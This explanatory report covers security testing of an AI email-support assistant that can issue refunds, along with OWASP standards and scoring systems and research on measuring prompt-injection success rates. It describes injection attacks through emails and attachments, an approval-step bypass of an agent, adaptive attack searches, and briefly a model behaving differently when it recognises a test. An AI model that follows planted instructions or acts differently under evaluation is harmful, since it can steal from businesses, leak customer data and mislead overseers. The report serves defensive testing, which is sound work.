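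The approval step depends on an employee who may be busy. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing whether urgency, confusion or a large number of requests can get a bad request approved. It also recommends testing single messages and longer exchanges separately, since a safeguard that works on the first message may fail by the tenth. For the shop, this means testing whole email threads as well as single emails.

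Finally, the testers vary the wording and formatting of their attacks and run each one several times.

### Scanners and human testers

Well-known automated scanners such as Garak, PyRIT and Giskard can do much of the repetitive work. *What do you mean by AI testing...?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, explains that these tools create attacks for known kinds of risk, send them to the model or application and evaluate the responses. Some use a language model to write new attacks. A company can also add examples based on its own application.

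A scanner can repeat an attack on the support assistant and try many variations much faster than a person, and it can rerun the same tests after the shop changes something. But its standard attacks don't target the shop's £50 limit or its delivery notes. Somebody has to discover that those features matter, write tests for them, and connect the scanner to the mail system and the payment account.

A simple automated search can find a leaked phone number, but it can't reliably tell whether a reply misleads a customer about their rights. For harms of this kind, the OWASP AI Exchange suggests having generative AI or a person evaluate the replies. If the scanner uses a language model to judge replies, the testers should also read some themselves, because the model can make mistakes.

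Agents are even harder to test automatically. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, a joint project with the AI Exchange, examines how PyRIT can test for problems such as memory poisoning and tool misuse, and discusses the remaining gaps in automated testing of autonomous systems.

Human testers have skills that a set of standard attacks can't replace. Huang includes social engineering among them, because getting round a model's safeguards can resemble manipulating a person. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends teams with expertise in both AI and attacking computer systems. For applications that search documents, it adds search engineering, because many failures come from broken permissions or unsafe file handling, and a tester who only writes prompts would miss them.

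A scanner's report is therefore closer to a vulnerability scan than to a penetration test, and the shop should find out which of the two it is buying.

### Judging success

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal, instead of a single pass or fail, because the model's behaviour varies. For example, if an attachment with planted text produces a £40 refund that the shop doesn't owe in 6 of 50 attempts, the rate is 12%.

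The rate is not the attacker's overall chance of success, since an attacker can send more than one email. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance, the probability of at least one refund from ten emails would be

`1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%`

Under the AI Exchange's procedure, a test fails if the shop can't accept the harm, given how likely the attack is. Testers should assume that attackers already know the attacks, so the likelihood of indirect prompt injection depends on how easily an attacker can get text into something the model reads. Here the likelihood is high because anyone can email the shop.

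An application can pass a test at one company and fail it at another, even if the attack succeeds equally often. A shop that gets an alert in time to cancel the refund may accept the risk and count the test as passed, while a shop that pays refunds instantly might count it as failed. This is a sensible way to manage risk, but it means that a pass depends on the company's tolerance for risk as well as the application's behaviour.

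Companies also influence which attacks the testers try. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends setting aside any attack whose success the company would accept anyway. This saves effort, but a more tolerant company may have fewer attacks in its test and fewer successes in its report. The testers should list the attacks they set aside so that the company can reconsider them later and other readers can understand the result.

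Ordinary mistakes by the model make successful attacks harder to count. OWASP's red-teaming guide raises the question of how testers can distinguish an inaccurate model from one that an attacker has influenced. If the assistant wrongly grants 2 of every 100 genuine refund requests, 3 wrong refunds from 100 attack emails would be weak evidence that the attack worked, so testers need results from harmless emails for comparison. OWASP concludes that testing has to rely on statistical thresholds and continuous monitoring, but someone still has to choose the thresholds.

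The OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing an attack because it rarely succeeds, if success would do great harm. It also gives little weight to a system's resistance to reworded attacks, because attackers can easily get tools that do the rewording. Such resistance may stop a customer who is playing around, but not a thief willing to make some effort.

Two competent firms could therefore follow the same guides and reach different verdicts on the same assistant. The guides provide much of the agreed written method that standard practice requires, but they don't yet make results comparable. To compare firms, a buyer would have to specify in the contract which attacks to run, how many times to repeat them and how much harm is acceptable.

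### Rating and reporting

The testers rate each finding so that the shop knows what to fix first. For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends considering how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effects last or spread, and whether anyone can reverse them. The shop may be able to recover a £40 refund, which the assistant can issue without approval, but it can't recall a customer's address once the assistant has emailed it to a stranger.

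A useful entry for the attachment attack would describe the route, the unearned refund, the settings used and how to reproduce the attack, and would report 6 successes in 50 attempts. It would also state whether the refund tool enforced the £50 limit, so that the shop knows how much a single successful attack could cost.

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends agreeing in advance which parts of the system to test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. The test report must also list any threat category left untested, under the rule that "coverage gaps are findings". Listing the gaps keeps readers from assuming that the system passed a test nobody ran, although it stretches the usual meaning of "finding", since nobody has shown that a gap contains a weakness.

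For the support assistant, the gaps might include emails in languages other than English and the rented model's training data. Without a list of these gaps, "no prompt injection found" could mean that every attack failed or that the testers never sent an attachment. The rule is particularly useful to someone who didn't order the test, such as a customer's security department, because they won't know what the shop and the testers agreed.

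The guides differ on whether testers should also propose fixes. OWASP's red-teaming guide asks for clear remediation steps, and cases in the *AI Testing Guide* end with a recommended fix. Huang limits the alliance's guide to finding weaknesses and refers readers elsewhere for ways to fix them. The shop should settle this before the work starts, or it may receive a report of weaknesses that nobody has agreed to fix. Developers can also consult *AISVS*, OWASP's list of security requirements for AI, which testers can use in penetration tests and audits.

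### Retesting

If the developer changes the refund tool to pay only when the warehouse has recorded a returned item, the testers again send their requests straight to the tool, then repeat the attachment attack. If neither test produces a refund without a return, they can close the finding about the refund tool, but the finding about the model's behaviour stays open.

Testers also send genuine requests, because a fix that blocks every refund would stop the attack but make the assistant useless. The OWASP AI Exchange calls this practice positive testing and also recommends checking that filters don't raise too many false alarms.

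A repaired failure may return unnoticed when developers change a prompt, a model setting, a tool's permissions or an approval step. OWASP's open-source *Agent Security Regression Harness* tests for such failures. Developers describe a misuse of the agent and the outcome they expect, and the software repeats the test as part of their normal development process. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) similarly recommends automated tests during development to check how well the guidelines given to a model withstand prompt injection.

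The OWASP AI Exchange recommends reviewing the selection of tests as attack methods and the application change, because repeating old tests will not reveal new attacks. It advises running the tests regularly, and at least before deployment, but sets no fixed interval like the 12 months in PCI DSS. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for continuous red teaming of agents.

Continuous human testing would be expensive for a small shop, which could instead run automated tests after every change and bring human testers back when the assistant gains a new tool or starts reading a new source of text. Either change could let an attacker use previously harmless planted text to steal money or data.

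## What the verification standards require, compared with those for web applications

The test guides explain how to attack the online shop's support assistant, but the shop also needs to know which protections the assistant should have. The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) lists the protections a website should have. In June 2026 OWASP published version 1.0 of a counterpart for AI, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS).

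### What AISVS 1.0 covers

OWASP created the project's public repository on 5 May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Xygeni's *OWASP Global AppSec EU 2026 Vienna* (2026) gives the release date as 24 June 2026, during an OWASP conference where Xygeni was exhibiting its security software.

Published counts of the requirements differ widely. OWASP's repository lists 191 in 12 chapters, but Xygeni reported 514 in 14 chapters, and OWASP's conference programme (2026) advertised more than 400, also in 14. The larger numbers probably describe drafts, since OWASP's repository listed 14 chapters before the first release. Privacy and human oversight no longer have their own chapters. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* lists human approval and a kill switch among the final requirements for agents, so some of the oversight material remains.

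A supplier that claims to meet "all 514 requirements" is therefore probably not using version 1.0. OWASP advises writers to include the version in every reference. For example, v1.0-C9.4.3 is the third requirement in the fourth section of chapter 9, which covers agents. It reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An assessor can compare the schedule with the dates the credentials changed.

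Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that serve customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most live systems, which would include the support assistant.

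AISVS deliberately leaves out ordinary web flaws such as SQL injection, and OWASP advises organisations in the preface to apply ASVS alongside it. AISVS also contains no method for assessing risk, so organisations still have to decide how much harm they can accept.

### Checking that a control exists, and that it works

According to the preface, an assessor should be able to validate every requirement objectively, through testing, inspection or audit. Some prompt-injection requirements are much easier to validate this way than others. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026), an unsigned review of the draft, describes several of these requirements. OWASP reorganised the chapters afterwards, so the draft's numbering and wording may not match version 1.0.

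Requirement 2.1.1, in the chapter on input validation, requires the application to treat all outside input as untrusted and screen it for prompt injection with rules or a classifier. The shop could show the assessor the filter's settings and a log of it blocking a test email. The assessor could then send attachments and delivery notes to check that no input bypasses the filter and reaches the model.

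All this proves that a filter exists. The review objects that the requirement sets neither a detection rate nor a limit on false alarms. If the shop receives 10,000 genuine emails a month and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, 100 customers will get no answer. The shop then has good reason to make the filter less sensitive, and it could still pass with a filter that catches few attacks.

A parallel catalogue from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has a similar weakness. It requires developers to validate untrusted input, and to block or clean any input in which they detect prompt injection. Because the second rule applies only to injections that are detected, a filter that detects nothing would satisfy it.

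Web standards could make stronger claims about input validation than AI standards can. An older edition of ASVS, which G5 Cybersecurity reposts, states that lists of allowed values and strict data types can eliminate more than 90% of injection attacks. A website can accept only digits in an order number, but a support assistant can't restrict customers' emails in that way and still be useful.

Requirement 2.1.2 is harder still to assess. It is also in the input chapter, but it concerns the model's behaviour. It requires the developer's instructions to override the user's, even over several steps. The assessor can confirm that the shop puts its instructions in the place the model's supplier reserves for them, but almost any application would pass that check. No set of test conversations can prove that the shop's instructions always override the user's, so the practical evidence is an attack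 success rate, and the shop and the assessor have to agree on an acceptable rate themselves.

The chapter on model output has the same problem. An assessor can test a scan that looks for leaked phone numbers, but can't prove that the model will never mislead a customer about a refund.

The requirements for agents are more like web requirements. In the draft, requirement 9.2.1 calls for human approval of high-impact actions, and the same section ties each approval to the exact details of the action. If an employee approves an £80 refund, nobody should be able to reuse that approval for £800 or for a different customer. The assessor can test this by getting an approval, changing the amount and checking whether the refund tool rejects the request.

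An assessor would need to test whether an approval step works, because checking only that it exists would miss flaws like the one in Snowflake's Cortex Agent. The review recounts how the security firm PromptArmor bypassed that agent's approval step in March 2026, using hidden text in a code repository. The agent asked for approval of risky commands, but the software that identified them did not check part of what a command could contain.

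Under requirement 9.6.4, application logic, never the model, must enforce access control. The assessor reads the code, then sends forbidden requests directly to the tools, as the shop's testers did with refunds above £50. Of the draft's requirements on injection, this one is closest to ASVS's rule on parameterised queries, because in both cases the right kind of control in the right place works however the attacker words the attack.

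Requirement 11.1.5, in the chapter on adversarial robustness, covers evaluation awareness, where a model behaves differently when it can recognise a test. The draft applies the requirement only at Level 3. The review recommends applying it at Level 1, on the grounds that every test result is otherwise suspect. That overstates the problem, because a refund tool that rejects unapproved requests will reject them whether or not the model recognises a test. The concern does apply to attack success rates, which are the only evidence available for requirements such as 2.1.2. An assessor could at least compare the model's replies to realistic emails with its replies to obvious test messages.

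Counting the requirements met would hide these differences. A shop that enforces refund limits in code but has no filter is better protected against theft than one with a filter but no limits, yet both would score 50% if an assessor checked only those two requirements.

### AISVS and ASVS compared

| | ASVS 5.0 | AISVS 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | About 350, in 17 chapters | 191, in 12 chapters |
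| Levels | 3 | 3 |
| Age | First edition 2009, current edition May 2025 | Repository opened May 2025, first edition June 2026 |
| How an application passes | It meets each requirement that applies at the chosen level | The same, but for some controls the assessor has to choose the measure of success |
| Tools | Some link requirements to scanner rules | Little such linking as of April 2026 |
| Use in contracts | An original purpose of the standard | OWASP recommends it for choosing suppliers |

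ASVS has also had time to spread into other organisations' rules. The UK Department for Education's *processing user input* includes requirements in the same "Verify that" form, and its cross-references appear to follow the numbering of ASVS 4.0. A supplier to the department may therefore be following ASVS requirements without having read the standard.

There is little evidence that AISVS is being used. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* reports that the consultancy sends questionnaires based on the standard to clients who are designing or building a system. Blueinfy says this leads to fewer redesigns but gives no figures. A questionnaire is a sensible way to start a design review, but an assessor would still have to check the developer's answers. The repository's GitHub stars rose from 26 in August 2025 to 437 after the release, which shows interest in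 the standard but not that people use it.

Most companies that would want to use AISVS cannot meet some of its requirements themselves. By the review's guess, a team renting its model from a supplier controls "maybe 10%" of what the standard covers. For example, a shop can filter emails and limit refunds, but its supplier controls the model's training. If the supplier provides no evidence, the assessor should record those requirements as unverified, because marking them "not applicable" would suggest that the risk was gone.

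OWASP partly acknowledges how unfinished the field is. The standard comes with a 60-page research wiki that covers all 191 requirements. For each requirement, the wiki lists the attacks it addresses, the audit steps and evidence to use, and known gaps. The entries on gaps include ratings of tool maturity, open research questions and warnings about implementation. The wiki could make assessments more consistent, but its advice goes beyond the text of the requirements, so two assessors can apply the same requirement without following the same steps. A buyer who wants assessors to follow the wiki's audit steps should write them into the contract.

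OWASP is already working on version 1.01. Its versioning policy allows minor releases to add, remove or substantially change requirements, so contracts should name the version too.

### How CVSS scores a web vulnerability

An assessor who finds a missing control, or a tester who exploits one, has to tell the shop how serious it is. For ordinary software, they usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10. The assessor answers a fixed set of questions about how an attacker could exploit the flaw and what damage would follow. In version 4.0, a calculator converts the answers into a score, based on how experts ranked similar combinations of answers.

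The table compares a severe SQL injection flaw with an example from OWASP's scoring guide for agents, in which an attacker injects instructions into a public agent that can generate code and reach internal systems.

| Question | SQL injection in a website | Prompt injection in OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the internet | Anywhere on the internet |
| Must the attacker evade a built-in defence? | No | No |
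| Does success depend on special conditions? | No | No |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | No |
| Must another person do something? | No | Yes |
| How badly could the attack affect the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data in the system? | High for all three | High for all three |
| How badly could it affect other systems? | Not at all | High for all three |
| CVSS 4.0 score | 9.3 | 9.4 |

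People can therefore use CVSS to score prompt injection, and they already do. Prem AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks in 2025* reports a score of 9.3 for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that let hidden text in a document expose a user's emails.

The score fits such flaws poorly in two respects. First, it captures little about how reliably an attack works. The training organisation SANS reported that Ken Huang, who chairs OWASP's scoring project, argued that CVSS cannot measure the unpredictable behaviour of agents. That is slightly unfair, because the question about special conditions covers attacks that may need several attempts, but it has only two possible answers. An attack on the support assistant that works 6 times in 50 gets the same answer as one that works once in 5,000, although the first would cost the shop far more.

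Permissions cause the other difficulty. The damage from a SQL injection depends mainly on what the database holds and what the website's account may do there, and both are usually fairly stable. With an agent, the damage depends on which tools the customer has connected, and the model's supplier can't know that. CVSS lets an organisation adjust a score for its own circumstances, but the shop would have to revise its scores every time it gave the assistant another tool.

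### What the AI Vulnerability Scoring System changes

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it according to how powerful the agent is. The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors. The support assistant might score as follows.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 1 | Issues refunds up to £50 |
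| Power of its tools | 0.5 | Can pay money, within narrow limits |
| Natural language drives its actions | 1 | Chooses tools on the basis of emails |
| Uses its surroundings to decide | 0.5 | Consults only orders and tickets |
| Unpredictable behaviour | 1 | Replies vary, with weak safeguards |
| Hard to trace decisions | 0.5 | Logs are incomplete |
| Long-term memory | 1 | Searches past tickets |
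| Changes identity or role | 0 | Always uses one account |
| Works with other agents | 0 | Works alone |
| Modifies itself | 0 | Cannot change its own settings |
| **Total** | **5.5** | |

The system then calculates how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 to fill:

`uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier`

`AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor`

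The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97 because anyone can copy an attack written in ordinary language. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

If the attachment attack on the shop has a CVSS score of 6.0 (medium severity), the uplift is 4 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 2.1. The AIVSS score is then 8.1 (high) with weak protections and 6.8 (medium) with partial protections.

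Under AIVSS, a protection counts as strong only if it is effective, validated and consistently enforced under real operating conditions. An email filter that nobody has tested against realistic attacks counts as partial at best. A filter could meet requirement 2.1.1 without such a test, so AIVSS is more demanding in this respect.

AIVSS handles permissions better than reliability. Its formula omits the attack success rate, and unpredictable behaviour can only raise the score. The attachment attack, which works 6 times in 50, scores 8.1. If the assistant were completely predictable and the attack worked every time, the factor total would drop to 4.5 and the score to 7.7. Unpredictability makes an agent harder to secure, but a shop deciding what to repair first would surely worry more about an attack that always works.

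The formula also gives flaws in powerful agents similar scores. In OWASP's example, the agent has a factor total of 9, which raises the score from 9.4 to 9.9. A minor flaw in the same agent, with a CVSS score of 2.0, would reach 9.0 and count as critical. OWASP anticipates such results and interprets them as a sign that the agent has too much power, so the company should restrict its tools, memory or autonomy before repairing the flaw. This is reasonable advice, but it gives little help in deciding which of twenty critical findings to address first.

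The score in OWASP's example also depends heavily on the initial CVSS answers. The example assumes that another person must take part in the attack, even though the attacker uses the agent's interface directly. If no one else were needed, the CVSS score would already be 10.0, and the agent's ten factors would make no difference. Some of these factors also overlap with CVSS. OWASP tells assessors to consider everything an agent's tools can reach when they judge the damage to other systems, then has them score the power of those tools again as one of the ten factors.

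OWASP advises assessors not to average the scores and to treat findings in the same severity band as equally urgent, so the difference between 9.4 and 9.9 has no practical meaning. The project's members agreed on 0.67 as a provisional value for the lowest mitigation factor, and they intend to adjust it when organisations report how well protections work in practice.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is still changing. When OWASP presented it in November 2025, it averaged the CVSS score with a score for the agent, so a severe flaw could score lower if the agent was limited. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) described it as a draft, with version 1.0 due in 2026. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and that version is on the project's website. The project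 is also drafting a decision tree to help organisations turn severity bands into repair decisions.

Until the AIVSS method is stable, a test report that uses it should also give the original CVSS score, the ten factor scores and the attack success rate. The shop could then recalculate the severity after removing a tool from the assistant, and would still know that the attack worked in 6 of 50 attempts.

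## Experiments on how far a test result can be trusted

The attachment attack on the shop's assistant succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts. Even if all 50 had failed, a later attempt could still succeed because the model's replies vary. The same email might be refused one day and produce an unearned refund the next. Fifty failures would still be evidence that the assistant resists the attack, but weaker evidence than readers might assume if the result were reported as a "pass".

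### What 50 failures rule out

Assume for the moment that every attempt has the same chance of success, `p`, and that no attempt influences another. The chance that `n` attempts all fail is then

`(1 − p)ⁿ`

If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Testers would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

By the same formula, if the true success rate were 5.8%, 50 attempts would all fail only about one time in 20. Fifty failures therefore make a rate above 5.8% unlikely, at the usual 95% confidence level, but a rate of 5% remains quite possible. At 5%, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have a 64% chance of getting at least one refund.

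| Attempts, all failures | Chance of missing an attack that works 1% of the time | Highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 0.3% |

A result with some successes is uncertain too. Six successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 24%. If the shop adds a filter and the retest finds 2 in 50, the filter may have helped, but a gap at least that large would appear in roughly a quarter of such comparisons even if the filter had no effect.

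Researchers sometimes publish these ranges. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which introduces a tool for generating attacks automatically, gives one for every success rate in its main tables. Two standard attacks failed in all 144 cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the paper reports this as 0%, with an upper limit of 2.6%. (Its formula is slightly more cautious than the one above.)

### Why real attempts are not independent

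Some situations are easier to exploit than others. Two assistants could each give way to prompt injection in 1% of attempts overall, but in different patterns. The first has a 1% chance of giving way to any email. The second gives way only to emails about one rare kind of order, which make up 1% of the mail, but it gives way to all of them. Testers who send one ordinary email 299 times will probably catch the first assistant but miss the second's weakness. To catch the second, they need to send 299 different emails.

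Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, measured how uneven the odds of success can be. They studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request, but testers calculate success rates for prompt injection in the same way. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings, collecting 49 replies to each request under each setting. Although a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time under almost all settings, more requests succeeded at least once in 49 attempts when the settings were more random, because some that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

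Attacks that are worded differently may also be essentially the same. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools and a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. In the worst case, the attack succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and in 11 against the other. Chance could explain part of that gap, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks. If so, a supplier that advertises thousands of attempts may have tested only a few kinds of attack.

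Attackers also learn from their failures. In the public challenge described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams tried to hijack an email assistant protected by various detectors. Successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, and 506 when another language model checked the emails. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded, and the number of attempts varied enormously among those that did. A test that ends after 50 attempts may stop before the testers understand the defence.

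Calculations that assume independence can therefore overstate what an attacker gains by repeating an attack that cannot work in a particular situation, and understate what the attacker gains by improving it. The 72% chance of a refund from ten emails, calculated earlier for the shop, depends on the same assumption, so it is only a rough guide.

### The US government's evaluation

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which showed how much a test result depends on the testers' effort. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

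CAISI tested agents that ran on the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. It used the AgentDojo benchmark, on which this model had been among the best at resisting attacks. In each scenario, the agent received a legitimate task and had to read data that contained hostile text. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task.

The staff spent several days fixing bugs in the benchmark and adding scenarios in which the attacker tried to run a program on the user's computer, copy the user's files in bulk or send personalised phishing emails. The agent frequently followed the hostile instructions in all three types of scenario.

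The strongest of the standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then red-teamed the model with the UK AI Security Institute to find attacks suited to it. The team developed the attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured them on office tasks it had set aside, so the attacks were not tailored to the test cases. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the chat, banking and travel environments, which the team had not used to develop them.

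Standard attacks succeeded against the agent 11% of the time and attacks adapted to it succeeded 81% of the time, though the agent itself had not changed. A report that gave only the lower figure would have been accurate about the standard attacks but badly misleading about a determined attacker. Both figures describe a model from 2024 and shouldn't be applied to current ones, but a buyer can ask of any test whether the testers adapted their attacks to the system.

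CAISI also measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate. Across five attacker tasks, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. In some scenarios, then, the attack must have had little or no chance of working, however often the staff repeated it.

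The 57% average also combined very different kinds of harm, from an innocuous email to a stranger to the theft and deletion of the user's largest files. CAISI found that running a malicious script was highly successful and highly damaging. Stealing files succeeded less often, but CAISI warned that this was no reason to ignore it. The shop should likewise ask for separate rates for unearned refunds and leaked addresses, because an average would not show how often either occurs.

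### Fixed attack sets and adaptive tests

Most published success rates still come from fixed sets of attacks, according to *AutoPI* (2026), which proposes an adaptive alternative. A fixed set is easy to rerun, but it measures resistance only to the attacks in it.

Jannawar (2026) compared the two approaches in *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a University of Washington project. Jannawar built an automated testing suite and three target applications: a basic one, a hardened one, and one that searches documents before it answers. The suite's fixed library has 279 prompts from hacking contests, an industry red-teaming competition and published research. It covers six of the ten risks on OWASP's list for language-model applications, so some prompts test for problems other than injection, such as misinformation.

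The hardened application resisted every prompt in the library, so a company that stopped testing there would have received a clean report. Jannawar then used an evolutionary search, in which software scores the application's replies, keeps the prompts that came closest to succeeding, varies them and tries again. The search broke through all three targets within three to five rounds.

Jannawar's results are good evidence that a fixed library of attacks can miss weaknesses that a modest automated search will find. They are weaker evidence of how quickly such a search would breach commercial applications, since there were only three targets and Jannawar designed both the targets and the search. An evolutionary search is also harder to repeat exactly than a library, because its variations are partly random. Testers can get some of the benefits of both by adding the attacks the search finds to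 the library for later retests.

The researchers in Zorz's article saw a similar gap in agents they had trained to resist injection. Standard attacks succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on two small models. Attackers that rewrote their text over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks across three models. The researchers had chosen those 40 tasks because they were known to be vulnerable, so the attackers' persistence explains only part of the difference.

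Public competitions bring in far more attackers than a testing firm could employ. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one, run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which over 400 participants attacked 13 leading models. Gray Swan counted more than 272,000 attempts, and over 8,000 of them (about 3%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once, which is unsurprising over so many attempts. The models' failure rates differed sharply, which is more useful for buyers to know. More capable models were not uniformly safer.

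Adaptive testing makes such comparisons harder, because testers who tailor an attack to each model no longer give every model the same test. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) addresses this problem in an October study of 14 models. Its method is adaptive but isolates variables, changing one condition while keeping the others fixed so that testers can tell what caused a difference in the results.

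A small experiment by Eric (2026), described in *第二週回顧*, a post on the Taiwanese technology site iT邦幫忙, shows why fixed conditions matter. Eric had tested several kinds of injection separately, but the tasks, model settings and definitions of success had varied. He therefore repeated the tests on one document summariser with the same model, data and five random seeds (numbers that determine a model's random choices). One technique that had succeeded in all five earlier runs succeeded in only three of five under the common conditions.

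Eric warns against calling three out of five a 60% success rate. The method *Learning to Inject* uses to calculate its ranges would give one of about 23% to 88%. He had also predicted that a different technique, spread over three messages, would do best, but it never succeeded.

### Attempts allowed in system cards

Companies that release a model often publish a system card, which describes how they tested it. The prompt-injection results in these cards are increasingly detailed, and a company that rents a model can use them if it cannot test the model thoroughly itself. The results are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker was allowed.

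The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reported results for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The last column of the table shows the results expected if each attempt were independent and had the same chance of success as the first.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
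|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% | – |
| | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | – |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | – |

Opus 4.5's failure rate could accurately be reported as 4.7%, for one attempt, or 63%, for 100 attempts. At ten attempts, the rate was almost as high as it would be if attempts were independent. At 100 it was far lower than independence would predict, which suggests that some scenarios resisted the attack no matter how often it was repeated. The single-attempt rate was not enough to calculate the rate at 100, so developers need to measure several attempt counts and publish all the results.

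The results for Opus 4.6 also depended heavily on the setting. An attack that never worked in the restricted coding environment often worked when the model operated a graphical interface. Neither setting closely resembles a shop assistant that reads email and issues refunds, so the card can help the shop choose a model but can't replace a test of the assistant.

Reports on later models describe further progress. In June 2026, Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, had also improved. That same month, OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Sol model 99.99% for resisting direct injection and 97.13% for resisting indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect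 Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the scores are the share of attacks resisted, about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with 1 in 35 indirect attacks. Customers can reach the shop's assistant only through email, so the indirect injection score is the more relevant one for the shop.

Even an external test can favour some models over others. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions and inserted an attack into each. The report advises caution in comparing models, because the attacking software had trained against Claude models and replaying a session on another model can cause unexpected behaviour. The attacker's goal also had to be achievable in a single turn, which excludes attacks that need several turns. With only 85 sessions, a success rate of up to 3.5% would still have been plausible for similar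 sessions even if every attack had failed.

Developers benefit from low attack success rates and security firms from high ones. The security firm PromptArmor advertises that its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, has the highest attack success rates against models from every provider. The firm also says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark to have recorded a success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model's clean results on other benchmarks depended on which attacks those benchmarks included.

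### Mistakes in judging success

All these rates also depend on counting successes correctly. In Eric's experiment, software searched the summariser's replies for a marker that the attack told the model to print. The software recorded one reply as a success because it contained the marker, but the model had refused to reveal the confidential data and had quoted the marker in its refusal.

Eric kept the software's count of one in five and put his own reading, none in five, in a separate column. This is better than replacing the first figure because readers can see where the automatic check went wrong. He also recorded separately whether the model completed its normal task, repeated the confidential value exactly, or revealed the same information in other words. A search for the exact value would miss a paraphrased leak.

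Errors of this kind can distort a comparison between models. The average rate that a judge reports is

`(share of real successes it catches × true rate) + (share of failures it miscounts × (1 − true rate))`

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The reported success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to mistake failures for successes with one model and to miss successes with the other. The researchers also cite a real case in which two kinds of automatic judge often classified a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful.

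False alarms matter most when attacks rarely work. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge catches 90% of those successes but also counts 2% of failures as successes. The measured success rate will be about 2.9%, and roughly two thirds of the recorded successes will be false. The testers can correct this by reading every recorded success, since there will be few. Finding the successes that the judge missed takes more work, because they are scattered among hundreds of apparent failures.

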